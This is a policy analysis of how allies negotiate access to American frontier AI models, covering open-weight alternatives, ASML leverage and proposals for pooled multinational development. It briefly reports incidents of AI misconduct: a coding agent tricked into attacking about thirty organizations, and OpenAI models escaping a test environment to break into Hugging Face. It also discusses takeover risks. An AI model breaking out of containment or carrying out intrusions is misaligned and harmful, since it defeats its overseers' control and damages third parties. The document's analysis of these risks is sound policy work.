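Suppose five countries could build an alternative worth 8 to each of them at a total cost of 5. A country that built it alone would be left with 3, less than the 6 it already has, so nobody would believe its threat to build alone. If all five share the cost, each pays 1 and is left with 7, and the American supplier can charge each of them only 1.5.

The supplier can then offer one member a private deal at 1.4. If that country accepts and leaves the pool, the other four would each have to pay 1.25 for the alternative, and the price they can negotiate rises to about 1.63. The supplier's total income increases from 7.5 to 7.9 despite the discount. Once three countries have left, the remaining two would get only 5.5 each from the alternative and are better off with what they had before. At the next renewal, every country pays 2, including those that took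 the discount.

Each bilateral agreement can benefit the country that signs it and still make a joint alternative less likely, even if nobody in Washington plans it that way. This mechanism is plausible but so far lacks direct evidence. The agreements signed to date do not forbid partners from pooling resources, and no study has measured how much any of them weakened a joint project.

Even if the five countries can afford to develop a frontier model together, pooling may not save them money on the first contract. If the supplier doesn't believe in the alternative until it exists, each country has to spend its 1 before negotiating. The finished alternative is then worth 8 to each country, and the price falls to 1. Including the 1 already spent, each country pays 2, the same as it would have paid without the pool. The investment saves money only from the second contract onward, and only if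 the alternative is still good enough by then.

Reiners reports that the European Union and Canada nonetheless want to combine their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. Ballesteros and Berild Lundblad (2026) argue in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* that Europe's future choices will depend on the capacities it builds now. In the example's terms, building them means raising Europe's outside option before the next negotiation.

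### Rival suppliers

Competition among developers should limit how much each can charge. If a country is negotiating with Anthropic, and OpenAI offers a model worth 9 to the country after subtracting OpenAI's price, Anthropic can get only 0.5. The European Commission was in roughly this position in the summer of 2026, when it used an OpenAI model for cyber defense while it waited for Anthropic's.

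If Washington blocked both companies, however, the country's outside option would fall back from 9 to 6. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise organizations to use suppliers in different countries and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They also cite an index in which all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States or China, so for most countries a second source at that level would have to be Chinese.

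Reiners thinks Europeans may find Chinese open-weight models irresistible, because they perform comparably to American ones and cost much less to run. Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports from July 2026 that Washington was considering restrictions on these models. If Washington also persuaded allies to avoid them, it would have influence over both American models and their main substitute.

*Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's electric-vehicle battery industry, describes why a state that controls a hub has reason to resist when its dependents look for other suppliers: its leverage depends on their having no alternative. Jacob Helberg, who hosted the Pax Silica summit, has published an essay that dismisses Europe's plans for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive. He may be right that the plans waste money, but if this pattern holds, he would also have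 reason to criticize them if they were working.

### The cost of losing customers

A supplier that cuts off one ally may frighten others, and the more it fears for its reputation, the less it can charge. Suppose that breaking off talks with a partner would cost the American side 2 in lost business elsewhere. A deal avoids that loss, so the two sides' combined gain rises from 4 to 6, and an equal split gives each of them 3. The American side's 3 includes the avoided loss of 2, so the price falls from 2 to 1.

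Satellite navigation shows that customers react to depending on a supplier. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even close allies pay for duplicates when they can't fully trust assurances. Similarly, China seems to have won a dispute with Japan in 2010, when it withheld rare-earth minerals, but Drezner notes that this weakened China's power to coerce in the long term.

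In 2025 the US administration relaxed its controls on Nvidia chips for China, reasoning that tight limits would hand the market to the Chinese company Huawei. Reiners concludes that Europeans exaggerate the danger of a "kill switch", because Washington could pressure them in ways that do less damage to its most profitable companies.

This reply is stronger for long or repeated cut-offs than for short ones. The AI companies lose the customers, but the officials who decide on a cut-off may care more about security or a trade dispute. The losses also come late. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* observes that President Trump will have left office before many parts of the EU's plan to reduce its dependence take effect. And some hubs keep their position despite much resentment. When Drezner wrote in 2020, Russian, Chinese and European efforts to move away from the dollar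 had achieved very little.

If lost trust hurts both sides, a guarantee of access could help both. A country that fears a high price at renewal will use a model less, or only where it can easily replace it, so the supplier sells less. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend assurances like those for energy and defense supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies. Reiners likewise urges Washington to guarantee access. Roberto Viola, the EU's senior digital official, went to Washington in June to sign the Pax Silica declaration. His main request was guaranteed access to advanced chips and models, but he did not get even an informal promise.

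### Dutch machines, Taiwanese and Korean chips

Partners also have things that American developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, the Dutch commentator Boekestijn (2026) proposes that Europe stop supplying ASML machines to the United States unless it gets access to advanced American models.

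In the example, such a threat lowers the price only if it would hurt the supplier more than the partner. The price falls from 2 to 1 if stopping exports would cost the American side 3 and the partner 1, but stays at 2 if it would cost each side 3. A ban on ASML's sales to American customers would cost the Netherlands a great deal, since ASML is its most valuable company. It would also work slowly, because American and Taiwanese factories could keep using the machines they have as long as someone maintained them.

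The United States can also pressure the same companies. After American lobbying, the Netherlands barred ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. IMD's *Digital sovereignty is not choosing Washington over Beijing* (2026) cites this as evidence of how limited Europe's sovereignty is. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would require allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls on China or face American restrictions on their chipmaking equipment, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper report that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg. The bill would cover the sale and servicing of an older type of ASML machine that China can still buy.

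The Dutch government has called the US bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On November 26 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill and is considering countermeasures if it passes. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has defended Europe's own export controls as effective (Euronews, 2026, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*).

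Europe has already gained a concession through ASML. France lifted its objections to joining Pax Silica only after it received informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's equipment. European negotiators therefore got an assurance about a product they control, but none about the models they wanted. The assurance may not last, because an informal promise from the administration does not bind Congress.

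Chip factories give Taiwan and South Korea leverage, but both rely on American military support, which limits their freedom to use it. South Korea had to accept the $350 billion investment agreement despite its chip industry. Counter-leverage is also unevenly spread. A hospital in Portugal benefits from the leverage that Dutch chipmaking machines provide only if the EU negotiates as a bloc, and a hospital in Kenya or Peru does not benefit at all.

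### The argument that few holders are safer

Partners would like more control because it would lower their price and their risk of being cut off. But wider control might also make the world more dangerous. The argument for keeping powerful models in few hands runs as follows:

1. The most capable models can help people do serious harm.
2. Each additional holder of a model's weights adds a chance that someone will misuse, leak or lose them.
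3. More developers competing for the lead means more pressure to neglect safety.
4. A small group can monitor one another and agree on limits more easily than a large one.
5. Therefore, fewer holders means less misuse and less racing.

There is good evidence for the danger of misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Most of what is known about the campaign comes from Anthropic.

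Arithmetic supports the claim about additional holders. If each holder has an independent 1% chance per year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 3% with three holders and about 40% with fifty. The true figures are unknown, and one careless holder may add more risk than ten careful ones. The claim about racing is also plausible. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that countries that see AI as a source of national power may try to lead in it, which might start an arms race.

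Limiting who held the weights did not prevent the Chinese campaign, however, because the attackers used an ordinary commercial service. The few holders are not always careful, either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Outsiders might have found some of these weaknesses earlier. That month, a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that a few closed models create single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect, although several of its members profit from open models.

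The most serious objection to concentrated control is that it could encourage racing. It reduces the number of developers only if everyone else accepts being a customer, and when a government shows that it can cut customers off, they have a new reason to become competitors, as Galileo's history suggests. RUSI made this point days after the June order and noted that a group including the defense companies BAE Systems and Thales UK had just announced a plan for a British frontier model. A policy of keeping frontier models in few hands may therefore last only if everyone else has reliable access.

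### The argument that few holders endanger everyone else

The opposing argument concerns what the holders themselves might do:

1. Powerful models give those who control them large economic, military and intelligence advantages.
2. The holders can deny these advantages to others, or watch how others use them.
3. Economic power helps its owners gain political power, which they can use to protect their position.
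4. Rulers who can replace soldiers and officials with AI no longer need those people's cooperation, which has stopped some past attempts to seize power.
5. Therefore, a few holders could coerce other countries, abuse their own citizens or take power permanently.

The claim that holders can deny access is the best supported, since the US government has denied access before. To link economic and political power, *Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that a company with market power has both the means and the motive to acquire political influence. His argument applies to many industries, and AI may be an extreme case because so many other industries depend on the same few suppliers.

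The premise about soldiers and officials is more speculative. Today's models cannot run an army or a tax office without people, and it is hard to say when they could. But people's ability to refuse orders is a check that would be difficult to restore. A general can refuse an illegal order, and the company that supplies the AI can also refuse, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, so even a large company can be penalized for refusing.

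One objection is that more holders can also mean more abusers. A dictator with a national frontier model could use it to watch citizens the government previously lacked the skill to monitor, and nobody abroad could switch it off. Ordinary people do not gain control just because more governments have it. Holders in the United States are also more constrained than some other governments would be, because the country has courts, elections and several competing developers.

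These two arguments can be reconciled. Theft and misuse become more likely as more organizations hold the weights, while coercion becomes more likely as fewer parties have a say in how a model is used and when its use ends. A few well-guarded copies could therefore serve many countries under rules that several governments set together. Under joint control, however, a dangerous model might keep running while ministers argued about whether to stop it. One compromise would let a single government stop a model immediately but require its partners' agreement to keep it off for more than, say, two weeks. Hospitals would still need a backup for those two weeks, and Washington would have to give its partners a vote on a decision it has so far kept for itself.

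## Whether partners could rely on open models or build their own

A government can use a strong model without American permission in two ways. It can download one whose developer has published the weights, or it can train its own, alone or with other countries. Downloading costs little and works today, but the developer decides what to publish next. Training would give a country full control over its model, but so far only American and Chinese companies have trained one at or near the frontier.

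### How far open models trail

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones on sale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the first day a public closed model had matched its score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

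Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability averaged four months between January and May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber ability in October. CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lagged by four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones, whose questions are secret. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a hospital's own records. A commenter on the blog Silicon Continent, who had co-written a proposal for a "CERN for AI", suspects Chinese developers of misreporting their results.

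A lag of even eight months hardly matters for summarizing patient records, but it matters more in cybersecurity, where an opponent may have the better model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment in July 2026 of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run commands of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the testers did.

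Defenders can still do a lot with an open model. Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't need a frontier model. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

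### Which countries build on Chinese models

Most national projects that started from a published model have used an American one. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) analyzed an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, which Chavez had helped compile for the think tank CNAS. By January 2026 the index had 50 language model projects, and 23 were known to build on existing weights. Some of the 23 used more than one model, so there were 36 uses in all. Meta's Llama accounted for 14, the French company Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six and Alibaba's Qwen for five.

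Qwen's share is small but recent, with one national project gained in each quarter of 2025: two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati model, K2-Think, appeared months after the announcement of OpenAI's data center in Abu Dhabi. Singapore's national program also switched from Meta's models to Qwen for the latest version of its Sea-Lion model, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Alibaba helped train it, while Singapore supplied regional data and evaluated the result.

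In September 2026 Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN released an Arabic model based on the Chinese model MiniMax-M3, according to *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. Ten months earlier, Washington had cleared HUMAIN to buy advanced Nvidia chips. American conditions on the chips evidently left the company free to choose a Chinese model.

The Chinese government has made open weights part of its diplomacy. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes how President Xi Jinping opened a Shanghai conference in July by offering AI as an "international public good" and launching a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Many analysts see the organization as a rival to Pax Silica. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, according to Xinhua's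 *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua is a state news agency with an obvious interest in the figure, but the data came from Hugging Face, an American platform. The figure doesn't show how many governments have adopted Chinese models, because it counts a student's experiment the same way as a ministry's new system.

### What a downloaded copy gives

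A ministry that runs an open model's weights on its own machines decides whether to withdraw that copy. Within the license, it can also decide who uses the model and for what, and train its copy further. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that no data goes back to the maker. The maker still controls the training and release of the next version.

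A user who rents an open model from a cloud company gets much less protection, because the company can end the service. Many people use open models this way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many suppliers, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 35 H100 chips, and serving users would take more. At the per-chip price of a large 2026 cluster, 35 chips would cost one to two million dollars. A ministry can afford that, but a national health service would need to run many copies at once. Smaller models are cheaper but weaker. In Mozilla's survey, developers put open models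 into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by security and compliance, so a ministry that wants a fallback should set it up before it needs it.

Partners may still need American approval for chips. Under the November 2026 rule, a local company in Thailand or Malaysia depends on a US license to get the newest ones, even if it only wants to run a Chinese model.

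Access to later versions of open models is less certain than access to current ones. Meta's AI chief has said that the company's newer model, Muse Spark, was not suitable for publishing in its current form, which matters to every country that built on Llama. Chavez also saw signs in the spring of 2026 that Alibaba was becoming more closed. In July, however, Alibaba promised to publish a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model, and Amazon released Ergo's weights in December. A developer that is willing to publish its models may also lack computing power. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed a shortage of chips.

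Political decisions could also interrupt the supply of open models. When reports spread in July that the US government might restrict Chinese open models, 179 founders and companies wrote to oppose limits on publication as such, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. According to Mozilla, the government had debated and rejected a ban by September. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, and the machines to run them, in case a later administration decides differently.

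The remaining problem is security, because anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Epoch AI researchers showed in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. A country's defenders and attackers get an open model on the same day. The country also has to trust a model it did not train, and experts cannot yet reliably inspect weights for hidden behavior.

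Chatham House, the British think tank, warns that a middle power relying on DeepSeek or Llama may still be dependent. That is true, but a hospital running its own copy of a Chinese model would see it slowly become outdated, whereas one using a hosted American model can lose access to it in an evening.

### The Oxford blueprint for pooled development

A country that wants a say in training could join others to train a frontier model. The most developed plan is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 29 researchers and policy specialists, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published it in November 2025. The memo argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" can feasibly produce frontier models and that these countries need one to protect their sovereignty. Bridge powers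 have substantial talent, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

The blueprint has no member list, staff numbers or firm timetable. Most of the computing power it counts on is European: Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, a French machine due in 2026, and five planned "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialized chips each by 2027. Members would share these machines, the cost of expert-labeled data and some of their private datasets.

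The main evidence that partners could find the staff to build their own models is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in one. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" many of them with good salaries and a public mission.

For governance, they propose a few core sites and appointed managers who can act quickly under the oversight of member states. Members would provide money, machines, data or people, and could receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, publish them or combine these methods.

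The blueprint's cost estimates extend earlier trends from real projects:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The columns overlap, because the cost of a run includes a share of the price of the chips. Neither includes the researchers' pay.

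### Whether the estimates hold up

Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of 2026 training programs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and expect it to reach $1 billion to $3 billion per model in late 2027. These estimates look reasonable, perhaps a little high. Ten countries could split the cost of a 2028 cluster for about $2 billion each, a large but affordable science budget.

Matching all the chips a leading developer owns or rents would be harder. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in December 2025. If a current chip is equivalent to two and a half H100s, matching that would take about 700,000 chips, which would cost $21 to $35 billion at the cluster prices Woodward and Rogoyski report. The five gigafactories together would roughly match what Anthropic alone was using in December 2025, but more than a year later and with many other European users waiting for time on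 them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI already has about 550,000 chips at a single site.

Anton Leicht, a policy analyst who writes on middle powers, puts the cost of an allied frontier project at about $500 billion, according to Reed's summary of a conversation with him. Leicht treats such a project as a last resort if cooperation with Washington fails. His figure is about 24 times the blueprint's price for a 2028 cluster. The difference makes sense if his figure covers many clusters and several generations of models, since the blueprint's covers only one cluster. Abecassis and colleagues expect pooled computing power to be enough for frontier models "in the next few years" but think that keeping up would probably take much more investment.

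They also argue that clever methods can replace some of the spending, and Epoch AI's data support this. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. That is about a tenth of Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which is much less certain. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's general index, against 150 for GPT-5. A disciplined team with modest hardware can therefore get close to a leading model within half a year.

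That result also weakens the case for the partnership, because Moonshot then published the weights. If a pool spent billions and ended up four months behind, its model would be about as good as one its members could have downloaded. To justify the cost, the pool has to build a better model or provide something a download cannot.

Abecassis and colleagues give three arguments against relying on open models. First, licenses can restrict how published models are used, and Llama's bars most military uses. Second, as open models become more dangerous, security agencies in the United States and China may stop their release. Third, countries that always follow have less productive economies and must repeatedly work to catch up. The second argument is the strongest, since Meta has already held back a model after a safety review. It makes the partnership a kind of insurance, which would be most valuable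 if developers stopped releasing open weights, but by then it would be too late to start building one.

### The Uppsala proposal

*Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 paper by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, revived the idea in light of the June shutdown. Both researchers are connected with Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament. The paper suggests that a small group of countries start and others join once the group's institutions work. Sweden could offer low-carbon electricity, researchers and finance, while other countries brought more chips. Hatz also co-wrote the Oxford blueprint, so the paper develops the same plan and isn't an independent assessment of it.

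It adds a way to share machines across borders. Chips that train a model normally exchange results so often that they have to be close together, and no single European site has enough power for a frontier run. In distributed training, each site works on its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes, so ordinary long-distance links are enough. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models, and that Europe has about a tenth of the operating AI compute of the United States, with a large gap likely until 2030.

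Their other argument is about safety. Access to Mythos 5 gave Europeans no influence over the training that produced its alarming behavior in the British cyber tests, but members of a partnership could decide what to reward in training and when to slow down. The two researchers add that a multinational developer would not be careful "by default".

### Objections to a pooled project

Slow decisions are probably the greatest danger. The blueprint cites CERN, Airbus and the fusion project ITER as precedents. But CERN does not compete with companies that could make its results obsolete within months, and ITER's machine has still not run, though its members signed their agreement in 2006. The computing needed for a given result halves about every eight months, so a model that takes a $1.1 billion run in 2026 would cost about $140 million by 2028, which a middle-sized country could afford alone.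 A partnership that spent two years arguing over sites and shares would therefore save little by pooling resources unless it aimed at the frontier of 2028.

The talent figure is also weak evidence, because citations measure published research, much of it years old, while running a training job on 100,000 chips takes engineering skills that companies keep secret. A researcher born in Toronto who now works at OpenAI counts towards the 87 but may not want to leave. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that research staff account for a quarter to half of a frontier model's development cost, and they doubt that money alone can buy the leading laboratories' know-how.

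The plan also assumes continued access to American chips, according to a note in the blueprint. The Commerce Department could refuse licenses for a gigafactory, much as it does for a suspected smuggler, so a pool would still need American permission at the start. But once the pool had the chips, Washington could not disable them by sending a letter, and members would have several years of independence.

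A new developer might also speed up the race. Abecassis and colleagues expect their partnership to encourage responsible work elsewhere by attracting researchers who care about safety. That could happen, but ministers who had spent billions to catch up would find it hard to tell voters they were pausing the project.

The commenter on Silicon Continent no longer favors a publicly funded competitor to the leading laboratories, but is also skeptical of relying on open models and wants Europe to build more computing power. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) similarly rejects both self-sufficiency and full dependence.

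### National and regional projects

National efforts are smaller and further along. Switzerland's Apertus, Spain's ALIA and the European Union's OpenEuroLLM are all training models from scratch, and 43 of the 50 projects in the CNAS index have published their weights in some form or promised to. Japan, India, Germany and South Korea have projects to build frontier models from scratch, according to Chavez. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are the strongest companies outside the two leading countries, but both fall below the frontier on estimated compute, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

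It is unclear how much money backs the announced plans. RUSI's account of the British coalition planning a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" includes no budget, computing capacity or release date. The EU's technology sovereignty package includes an open source strategy and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which cannot fund anything until governments and the European Parliament agree to it. The EU's separate InvestAI program aims to "mobilise" €200 billion, but that target includes private money nobody has yet committed. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the EU has actually committed just over €20 billion to AI computing.

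The Emirates have reportedly spent more than any of these, about $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024. Their Falcon models have open weights. About 70% of the projects in the CNAS index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A national data center can make a country less reliant on American cloud services but more reliant on American hardware.

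Analysts disagree about what these projects are for. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, argues that a country that wants full sovereignty has to compete at the frontier, and calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". *Against Comparative Advantage* argues instead that governments should keep seeking access to American frontier models and maintain their own weaker models as an always-on fallback. The second view fits public services better. If a hospital loses its main AI supplier, last year's model can still draft its letters the next day. Leicht's standard fits military and cyber uses, where being a year behind could mean losing.

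Singapore's experience supports the cheaper approach. Its leaders concluded that competing with larger countries on computing power would be a distraction, even though its Sea-Lion model had been a success, according to GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race* (2026). Indonesia has since used Sea-Lion as a base for its own Sahabat-AI, according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, which shows that one country can build on another's modest model without a treaty.

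### Who would control a pooled model

The table shows what each approach offers a country. The costs in it come from Woodward and Rogoyski, except for the pooled cluster's, which comes from the blueprint.

| Approach | Rough cost | Powers the country gains | What it still needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an open model on national machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Setting terms within the license; withdrawal | New versions, chips |
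| Adapt an open model to national needs | Single-digit millions more per model | The same, plus limited further training | New versions, chips |
| Train a national model well behind the frontier | From single-digit millions, for the level of 2023 | All four, over a weaker model | Chips, researchers |
| Pool frontier development | About $21 billion for a leading cluster in 2028 | All four, shared with other members | Chips, researchers, agreement among members |

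A successful pool would give the world a third center of frontier development beside the United States and China. A hospital in a member country would be less exposed to an order from the US government. Whether control became more widely spread would depend on where the weights were kept.

Suppose ten countries pay for a model and one of them hosts it. The other nine would depend on the host about as much as they now depend on the United States, though they would have an agreement to appeal to. If members could cut one another off by majority vote, each would depend on nine other governments instead of one. Giving every member a full copy would solve this, because no vote could switch off a model running in another country, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the model from.

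Countries outside the group would gain little unless the pool published its models or sold access on fair terms. Abecassis and colleagues think that members with different interests would find it harder than a single government would to refuse access to all outsiders. Those differences could also stop members from agreeing on whom to admit. A closed pool would give Kenya or Peru one more foreign supplier, which would help with the price but give them no vote in the pool's decisions. They could keep using a model once it was published, but members would be least willing to publish the most capable cyber models.

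Commitments open to many countries have a different purpose. On November 9, 2026, Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. According to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026), the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down systems that go wrong. They also agreed to disclose their frontier models' capabilities and risks.

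An early warning could be very useful to a small country with no testing institute. But the signatories did not promise to keep a model available, and the shutdown commitment lets the developer decide whether to withdraw one. It is also unclear how anyone would enforce the pledges, and the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. If the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one of June 12, Anthropic would have to obey, whatever it had signed in Paris.
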